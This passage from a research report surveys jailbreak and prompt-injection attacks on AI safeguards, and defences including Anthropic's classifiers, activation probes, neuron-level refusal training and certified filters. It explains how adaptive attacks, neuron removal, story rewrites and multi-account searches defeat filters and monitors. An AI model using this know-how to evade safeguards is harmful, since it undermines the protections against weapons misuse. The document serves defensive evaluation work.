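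This could happen because the fixed attack often failed even without any defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the adaptive one in 100%. On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the adaptive one succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a useless defence on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have measured a perfect score.

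Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on added instructions work no better than having no defence. This is true for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. With about 80 test cases, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. They expect that a larger search would also break GPT-5 Mini reliably, which may well be true, but they did not run one.

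PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it in place, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% when undefended. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Knowledge of the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on an open-weight Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without being designed for the defence, and in 95% when the attacker fully knew how MELON works. Most of this success came from persistence and feedback. Keeping the design secret would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded with full knowledge.

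The tests of filters also gave the attacker an advantage by revealing the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a hosted provider can hide. The human testers had less information. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could see what the model did but did not know whether a defence was in place.

Humans and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% within its limit of 800 queries. However, this compares many people with a single run, and a large group will probably include someone who succeeds even if each person's chance is small. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

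The competition also showed that a defence can be broken and still make attacks much harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, raising the average number of attempts per success from 9 to about 250. But on GPT-5 with little reasoning, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. With PromptGuard, it rose on five of six models. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. Attackers' skill and practice probably varied between challenges, so the share of successful submissions depends on who took part as well as on the defence.

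Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop users from getting help with harmful tasks. The adaptive attacks defeated both almost every time, but neither is a commercial system with several layers of defence. The twelve results are therefore strong evidence about how researchers evaluate defences, but weaker evidence about the safeguards around a model like Claude or GPT.

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated black-box method had found universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's, which had withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming. AISI also reported that random search failed even against basic classifiers. Researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere built a layered pipeline that held three ordinary attacks to a 0% success rate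 on requests related to catastrophic misuse. An attack aimed at the pipeline's layers succeeded on 71% of those requests, or 33% when the researchers developed it without access to the pipeline.

A tester who used only the ordinary attacks would have concluded that the pipeline was extremely secure. FAR.AI's leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, so it could miss a similar weakness.

### Measuring robustness in hours

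Even if almost every safeguard eventually fails against an attack fitted to it, an evaluator can still measure how much work the attack takes. AISI does this by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave times for two leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both figures are for biological misuse, which is usually among the best-defended domains.

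AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It considers one strong if the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This standard addresses a weakness in FAR.AI's test, which did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct.

Times since then have stayed in the same range. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on that model, released in April, as the company's strongest to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

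The tests covered different domains, and a single time is a very imprecise estimate of the average, so the fall from seven hours to six does not mean that safeguards got weaker. If the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, the continuous version of the geometric distribution used earlier for numbers of attempts, one result of 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from 1.9 to 277 hours.

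The 40-fold increase is harder to dismiss. If two models were equally hard to break, the chance that the second would take at least r times as long as the first is

P = 1 / (1 + r),

or about 2.3% for 7 hours against 10 minutes (r = 42). The second model was therefore probably harder to break. This doesn't establish that the whole industry improved 40-fold in six months, because companies differ so much at any one time. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The same model could take five hours in biology and ten minutes in other domains.

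Models do not become more robust simply by becoming more capable. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and additional training.

The number of hours an expert takes to develop an attack can include studying how a safeguard responds, forming a theory of why it fails and combining several weaknesses, work that the count from a random search can't cover. But the number also depends on the expert's skill, and Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it hasn't measured this.

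Results also depend on the attackers' tools. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes Davies's team using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts after the model had refused direct requests. The time spent on one model doesn't include the months or years spent developing such tools. A team with better tools may finish in an hour what takes another team a week, which would make the same safeguard look weaker in its results.

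Finding a universal jailbreak may be slow only the first time. Once someone publishes one, others can reuse it until the provider blocks it. The ten-minute result came from reusing a published jailbreak in this way. Estimating how much a safeguard delays attackers in general therefore also requires knowing how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly the provider blocks them.

Researchers disagree about whether delay should count as robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no stronger if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues deny that a defence is secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors could overcome it in a day. AISI argues that even safeguards that eventually fail can delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

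The stricter view is right about a developer who claims that a safeguard can't be beaten. AISI's argument is convincing for misuse, though, because many people who would spend ten minutes on an attack won't spend a day on it, and most lack the skill to use that day well. A few hours of expert work is still a small obstacle to a well-funded group that wants a weapon.

Whether a jailbreak is worth hours of work also depends on what the model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete a simulated network attack that AISI had spent five months building. AISI ran the test without the usual safeguards, so it measured the model's ability and not its resistance to jailbreaks. Still, an attacker would have much more reason to spend six hours on a jailbreak if it unlocked abilities like these.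 AISI also observed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra carrying out original security research on their own. If attackers can use such models to look for jailbreaks, hours of human labour will become a less useful measure of how hard a safeguard is to break.

### The evidence on the defenders' side

Published attacks usually do much worse when a filter is in place. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies often tested attacks on models with no filter. They collected 417 harmful requests, ran them through known jailbreaks and counted how many got past a filter's checks on both the prompt and the response. Nearly every technique they tested could be detected by at least one filter.

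The choice of filter made a large difference. Xin and colleagues tried nine attacks on each of five small open-weight models, for a total of 45 combinations. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acted as the filter, no more than 9% of the attacked requests passed both checks in any combination. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the share reached 81% in the worst case.

A developer also has to choose filters before knowing which attack will come, so it is little help that some other filter would have caught it. Using all the filters at once would cause more false alarms. Xin and colleagues conclude that existing filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing legitimate requests.

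The study by Xin and colleagues and the re-test by Nasr and colleagues both include a filter called PromptGuard. In the first, it let through no more than 4% of the known jailbreaks in 41 of the 45 combinations. In the second, a newer version failed to stop the adaptive attack on Gemini in 94% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first study tested jailbreaks and the second tested prompt injections. But both are consistent with a filter that recognises familiar attacks well and can't stop an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until it passes.

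The known attacks were developed to get past a model's refusals, often with no filter in place. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced ones evaded detection but worked less well on the model. This tradeoff helps defenders. Text that looks harmless enough to pass a filter may no longer convey the request clearly, so each added check can narrow the range of prompts that still work. The 71% success rate against the layered pipeline suggests that this range may still be wide enough for an attacker who considers all the checks together.

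Most people who try to misuse a model are likely to copy an attack rather than invent one. In their case, the results of Xin and colleagues are a better guide than those of Nasr and colleagues, if the provider uses a good filter and keeps it up to date.

Laboratory testers also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. AISI's automated method took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. AISI withheld some details of the method, and Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific countermeasures before publication. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar cooperation on safeguards against biological misuse, in which government testers look for weaknesses and the company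 fixes them.

AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the research paper on the method, reports that the search triggers relatively many flags before it succeeds. On a standard account, those flags would probably have led to a ban. A determined attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, though this takes more work and may leave a pattern that the provider can detect. AISI therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a filter that judges each prompt separately lets the attacker try again after every block.

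## Which defences remove structural weaknesses?

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can add it to a filter's training data, along with some variations, so that the filter blocks similar prompts. This is quick, but it doesn't change the property of the safeguard that made the prompt work, so other prompts can exploit it. Changing that property takes longer and may mean redesigning the safeguard. Anthropic has done both with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check Claude's traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

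### Reading the request and the response together

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and restricted subjects, which they call a constitution. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each subject, and the team translated and paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreaks. The team fine-tuned two language models on these examples, one to classify prompts and the other to classify answers. The output classifier scores the answer again at every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through without delaying harmless ones.

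Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

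Anthropic could update the constitution and generate new training data whenever threats changed, but this couldn't fix a weakness caused by what each classifier received as input. An output classifier that receives only the model's answer must classify identical answers the same way, whatever the prompts were. If an attacker gets the model to use an innocent name for a dangerous substance, the answer may be identical to one that would be harmless after an ordinary question. The classifier must then be wrong in one of the two cases, however large it is and however many examples it was trained on.

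An exchange classifier computes f(x, y) from both the prompt x and the answer y, so it can give different verdicts on the same answer after different prompts. When Anthropic replaced its two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often. The new classifier avoids errors that were unavoidable under the old design, but it may still misinterpret a disguised word, especially if it has much less computing power than the model it protects.

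Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic reports that some of these jailbreaks reduced the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied a lot between techniques, so the company expects attackers to find some that preserve more of the model's ability.

### How a cheap first stage reduces the cost

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

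c₁ + e · c₂.

In the final system, the first stage is an activation probe, so c₁ is close to zero. During a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Escalation doesn't interrupt the user, so the probe can have a much lower threshold than a filter that refuses every exchange it flags.

For escalated exchanges, the system combines the results of both stages:

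z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier,

where each score is the logarithm of the estimated odds that the exchange is harmful. The system blocks the exchange if z is above a threshold.

Training the probe was harder than training an ordinary classifier because each example had a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with the same sentences as a harmless one, and standard training would push the probe's estimate for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one unusual word wouldn't cause a refusal.

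| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

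Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Compared with the separate classifiers, it uses about 29 times less.

The final system refuses 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% published in 2025. When the company measured its earlier design again for the new paper, the rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

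### What counted as a universal jailbreak

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts, but nobody found one strategy that got it to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's answers. An automated grader scored each answer against a list of expected points, and "comparable" meant at least half the undefended model's score.

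One attack, which took 30 hours to develop, reached that standard on more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues class it as a high-risk vulnerability, but they count an attack as universal only if it gets detailed answers to all the target questions. Sharma and colleagues had required success on the vast majority of queries in a domain, and FAR.AI's threshold is 75%, or six out of eight. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on using the strictest of these thresholds.

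The criterion also does not count partial help, although someone who already understands most of a process may need only one answer. It measures how detailed the answers are, but not whether the instructions would work. The result applies to human red-teamers, whereas AISI's automated method did find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

Finding only one high-risk vulnerability is too little evidence to show that the final system is more robust than the others. At the rate measured for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, that chance would be 48%. On the other hand, Anthropic offered larger rewards in the later tests and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, which should have made vulnerabilities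 easier to find. The evidence for a large cost saving is much stronger than the evidence that the final system is more robust than the previous cascade.

### When do two layers fail together?

Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and that either can block a request alone. If their failures are independent, both miss only 0.01%. More generally, if each has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

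P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

| Correlation between misses | Requests that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures 11 times as common.

Shared training data is a likely source of correlation between filters' failures. Suppose 2% of harmful requests are written in a style that appears in neither filter's training data. If each filter misses half of those requests and catches all the others, each has a miss rate of 1%. Even if their failures within that style were independent, 0.5% of all harmful requests would get past both. An attacker who wrote every request in that style would get past both a quarter of the time. An average over ordinary harmful traffic can therefore greatly overstate the protection against someone who has found a gap that the filters share.

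A shared model has a similar effect, because its refusals and an activation probe depend on the same internal states. For example, Karne's detectors missed most of the indirect requests that the model answered.

Anthropic's probe and text classifier also overlap in their training. In the main experiments, the probe was trained on another Constitutional Classifier's scores, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. Reading activations instead of text seems to add some independence, even when the training data is largely the same.

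A cascade doesn't multiply the miss rates of its stages, because a request that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the stages miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful requests that reach them, the total is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂.

If each stage misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, the cascade misses 1.99%, nearly 200 times as many as two independent filters that both check every request. Anthropic can reduce the probe's miss rate, m₁, by setting its threshold low, but an attacker who reliably gets past the probe avoids the stronger classifier entirely.

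### Can an attacker fool an activation probe?

Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini removed one weakness but left others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that read prompts and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages a score over all the tokens, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only about one part in 9,000 of the average. It missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those placed in very long prompts.

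A probe that instead used the highest-scoring tokens missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But it wrongly flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. Among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. The team selected a design that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training an existing design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

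The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 9% of plain short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as the filter, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. Google DeepMind has deployed probes based on this research, but the team acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic argues that tricking a model's final output is easier than manipulating its internal representations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a probe that reads activations while the model answers. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two types that keep harmful content away from the tokens it reads. It caught 65% of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tried 21 versions of a prompt and kept the one with the lowest probe score, and 30% of these attacks succeeded. On a Mistral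 model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

Twenty-one tries is a very small search, so the result is evidence against the idea that probes are inherently hard to fool. But the attacker had to see the probe's scores, which a hosted provider has no reason to reveal. Anthropic's claim may therefore hold for its own customers but not for anyone who can run a copy of the model and the probe.

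### Training the model's internal states

Filters leave the model itself unchanged, so if they fail, the attacker faces only its refusal training. Some researchers try to make that training more robust by working on the model's activations. In latent adversarial training, a developer looks for a small change δ to the activations a(x) that makes the model behave as badly as possible, then adjusts the weights θ so that it behaves well anyway:

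min over θ of the average over x of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, a(x) + δ),

where L is larger when the model's behaviour is worse and ε limits the size of the change. One such change can stand for many different prompts, including some that nobody has written yet. But no prompt may be able to produce that change, in which case the training is partly wasted, and a real jailbreak may move the activations further than ε. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes another method that trains activations, and tests it against attackers trained separately on each defended model. This is a much better test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

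Circuit Breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers. If h_old and h_new are a model's activations before and after training, the method reduces

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful examples, and
‖h_old − h_new‖ on harmless ones.

The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The training therefore turns harmful activations away from their original direction and leaves harmless ones roughly unchanged.

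*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested Circuit Breakers again, this time against attackers who can edit the model. Earlier research had found that switching off 1 to 5% of a model's neurons can remove most of its refusals with little damage to its other abilities. Removing a single direction from the activations can have the same effect. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call safety training "fragile" when refusals depend on so few parts of the model.

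Their own defence trains the model to refuse without those parts. They identify the neurons that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then switch these neurons off gradually, starting with the most important, while training the model to keep refusing harmful requests with the remaining neurons. After training, they switch the disabled neurons back on, and refusals no longer depend on them alone.

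The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns are average harmfulness scores between 0 and 1, and the fourth is the share of harmful requests answered.

| Defence | Neurons removed (found by comparing prompts) | Neurons removed (found with probes) | One direction removed | Fixed black-box jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 48% | 5% |
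| Circuit Breakers | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 16% | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 22% | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 18% | 1% |

Circuit Breakers performed well against most of these attacks but gave almost no protection against one way of choosing which neurons to remove. A developer who tested only the other attacks would have missed this weakness. Deep Refusal, another fine-tuning method, was more consistent but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

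Further experiments on a small Gemma model suggest that switching off the neurons during training makes the defence more effective. The same kind of training with no neurons switched off lowered the harmfulness score after an attack from 0.71 to 0.52, while the full method lowered it to 0.23. Switching off random neurons was barely better than switching off none.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also attribute the improvement against black-box jailbreaks to spreading out the refusal mechanism, since they didn't train the model on jailbreak prompts. This would be important evidence that correcting a structural weakness protects against attacks the developer hasn't seen. But they didn't report black-box results for the version trained without switching neurons off, so some or all of the improvement may come from the extra refusal training.

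Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's adaptive test was also rather weak. The attacker used the same method to find and remove neurons, with 15 rounds instead of 5, and did not try a new attack designed around the defence. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the extra rounds raised the score from 0.11 to 0.25, still far below the undefended model's 0.81. They also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, though anyone who can remove its neurons can usually fine-tune it too.

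Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, looked for signs of safety training in the model's output probabilities. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible first token of its answer after harmful and harmless requests, and selected the 500 tokens whose probabilities differed most. Their filter blocks a new request if its pattern of probabilities for those tokens is close to the patterns for known harmful requests.

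Tokens selected on one model also worked on others, with an average accuracy of about 97% across 36 pairings of six models. The filter was 68% accurate on a Gemma model before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 94% accurate afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the signal, although the same training also teaches a model to answer conversationally.

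Defenders can use a signal common to many models without access to internal states, but it may help attackers just as much, because they could study it on an open-weight model before attacking a hosted one. In a comparison on a single Llama model, the filter caught 98–100% of four types of jailbreak, but only 78% of those that another model had refined over several attempts. None of the attackers had adapted to the filter, so it would probably catch fewer jailbreaks from one who did.

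### Limiting what an attacker can learn

The provider of a hosted model controls most of the information an attacker can use to adapt. Suppose a request has to get past three layers, and a random change of wording has a one-in-100 chance of getting it past each one. If the system always gives the same refusal, the attacker needs a change that works on all three at once, which takes about a million attempts on average. If the refusal shows which layer blocked the request, the attacker can solve one layer at a time and needs only about 300 attempts, provided that later changes don't undo earlier ones.

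Timing can reveal the same information. An immediate refusal probably came from an input filter, while an answer that stops mid-sentence shows roughly where the output classifier's score crossed its threshold. The provider could avoid this by checking each answer in full before showing any of it, but users would have to wait longer. Sharma and colleagues require that users see answers as the model writes them. Less informative refusals also make it harder for a legitimate researcher to understand what went wrong and rephrase the question.

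Secrecy works better when the secret is easy to replace. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key, so an attacker who knows how the method works still can't build an accurate copy to practise on. In tests on a small Qwen model, the monitor withstood adaptive attacks substantially better at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A provider can also use such a monitor to review conversations afterwards, so the attacker doesn't immediately learn whether an attempt was detected.

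Rate limits slow a long search, and account bans penalize failed attempts. Both work best when the provider looks for patterns across many queries. Suppose a classifier flags half of an attacker's prompts and 0.05% of everyone else's, and the provider reviews any account with five flags in its last 100 prompts. The attacker will reach that limit after about ten prompts. If flags are independent, an ordinary user has about a 2 in a billion chance of getting five flags in 100 prompts.

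A classifier that misses half of all harmful prompts can still expose an attacker who has to fail repeatedly before succeeding, though it would be a poor filter for single messages. If each account lasted ten prompts, an attacker who needed 2,400 prompts to screen candidate jailbreaks would go through 240 accounts.

The time window matters because anyone who sent 10,000 harmless prompts would collect five flags on average. Flags also aren't independent. A toxicologist might trigger several in one afternoon, so human review is safer than an automatic ban. This monitoring is also much less effective against someone who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model, or copies a published one, and sends it to the hosted model only after it works.

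### Raising the cost or removing the weakness

Bans, rate limits and vague refusals make attacks more expensive without removing the weaknesses they exploit. The main argument for them is that a developer doesn't have to know what those weaknesses are. If a system has several, which would take c₁, c₂ and so on hours to find and use, a well-informed attacker spends

min(c₁, c₂, …).

If the fastest attack takes six hours and the next fastest takes seven, blocking the fastest one delays an attacker by only one hour. A measure that triples the time every attack takes raises the minimum from six hours to 18.

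But this extra work falls mainly on the person who develops an attack, not on those who copy it, and it shrinks if accounts become easier to obtain or if AI systems take over the searching. Removing a weakness has a more lasting effect because it doesn't rely on attackers giving up or not knowing how the defence works. For example, an attacker with unlimited accounts and a full description of the exchange classifier still can't make it evaluate an answer without the prompt.

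Removing a weakness is therefore most worthwhile when many attacks depend on it, as they did on the separation between Anthropic's input and output classifiers. For weaknesses that nobody has identified, making attacks take more effort is often the only option. A company that publishes its model's weights doesn't have that option, so it has to rely on changes to the model itself.

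## What can be proved about a safeguard, and what is accepted in place of proof?

A certificate proves that a safeguard makes the same decision for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, it might prove that a filter blocks a particular harmful prompt no matter which 20 tokens are added at the end.

A certificate is a proof that covers every input in a given set, so even an attacker who has the filter's weights and understands it perfectly can't get past it with an input from that set. A certificate can therefore rule out some structural attacks, which a random search can't do. Its value depends on how many of the attacks people would really use are in the set.

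Checking every input separately is normally impossible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens. A certificate therefore needs an argument that covers them all without checking each one.

### A filter with a short proof

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed such a filter, which they call erase-and-check. It uses an ordinary filter as its base. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, it does the following with each prompt it receives:

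1. Run the base filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the base filter on the rest, then do the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to d.
3. Block the prompt if the base filter flagged any of these d + 1 texts.

Suppose the base filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds a suffix α of l tokens, where l is at most d. Erase-and-check receives P + α. After it erases l tokens, only P remains, so the base filter flags it and erase-and-check blocks the attacked prompt.

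The proof assumes nothing about the suffix except its length. It works even if the suffix completely fools the base filter, because at some point erase-and-check removes the suffix and runs the filter on the original request. For any set of harmful prompts,

share blocked after any such attack ≥ share the base filter flags with no attack.

Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate the certified detection rate without running an attack. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public set. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 prompts kept for testing. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Without the erasing step, 20-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past the same DistilBERT filter.

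Llama 2, used as a filter, doesn't always give the same verdict on the same text, so the certificate guarantees a minimum chance of detection per attempt, and the attacker can try again. If the filter had a 92% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts would get through 57% of the time.

### The price in computing and false alarms

Protecting against added text in other places takes many more checks. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, erase-and-check has to try erasing every block of up to the maximum length. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt, it has to try every combination of positions. For a received prompt of 50 tokens and up to three scattered tokens, the number of checks is

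C(50,0) + C(50,1) + C(50,2) + C(50,3) = 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876,

where C(50,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 50 tokens.

Every extra check adds another chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. If the base filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate over n checks is 1 − 0.99^n.

| What the attacker can add | Checks for a received prompt of 50 tokens | False alarms if errors are independent |
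|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1% |
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 19% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 | over 99.9% |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 20,876 | practically 100% |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | about 18 million | practically 100% |

To keep false alarms at 1% over 20,876 independent checks, the base filter could make only about one error in 2 million.

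Erase-and-check's errors on versions of the same prompt are far from independent, so it flags many fewer harmless prompts than it would if they were. When protecting against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had included shortened versions of harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. When they protected against inserted blocks, DistilBERT's false-alarm rate rose from zero to 1.7% (two prompts out of 120) at maximum lengths of both 10 and 30 tokens. Llama 2 did worse, and they stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because its accuracy had fallen too far and its running time had grown too long.

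Computing time is more limiting when the tokens are scattered through the prompt. On one data-centre processor, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

Some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself, so better training can't remove them. Suppose the base filter flags "How do I build a bomb". The certificate then guarantees that erase-and-check will block that text followed by any short suffix, including "shelter", so it must block a harmless question about bomb shelters. A developer could train the base filter to pass the shorter text, but then the certificate would no longer cover it. Protection against insertions anywhere makes this problem worse because erase-and-check must also block harmless prompts in which other text surrounds or interrupts a harmful phrase.

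Kumar and colleagues also describe a faster version that checks only a random selection of the shortened texts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. But these attacks targeted only the base filter. An attacker who knew about the random selection could look for a suffix that fools the base filter until the last added token is removed. The filter would then flag only one shortened text, which the faster version would have a 30% chance of checking. The proof therefore supports a detection rate of 30%, and the rest of the measured rate depends on how attackers behave.

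### Certificates from random noise

Proofs about existing neural networks are difficult. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes exact and conservative methods. Exact methods determine whether any small change to an input can alter a network's answer, but at the time nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that no such change exists or reach no conclusion, so a network they fail to certify may still be robust.

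Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and a share p of the noisy copies, above one half, gets the winning answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the input shorter than

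R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

To see why, suppose that the attacker moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of them cross into the region where the classifier gives the other answer. The proof considers every possible region that contains a share p of the original cloud and asks which loses the most when the cloud moves. The answer is a region with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that case, the share of copies with the winning answer falls to

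Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other region loses no more than this, so the result holds for every classifier.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change one pixel of a photograph from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

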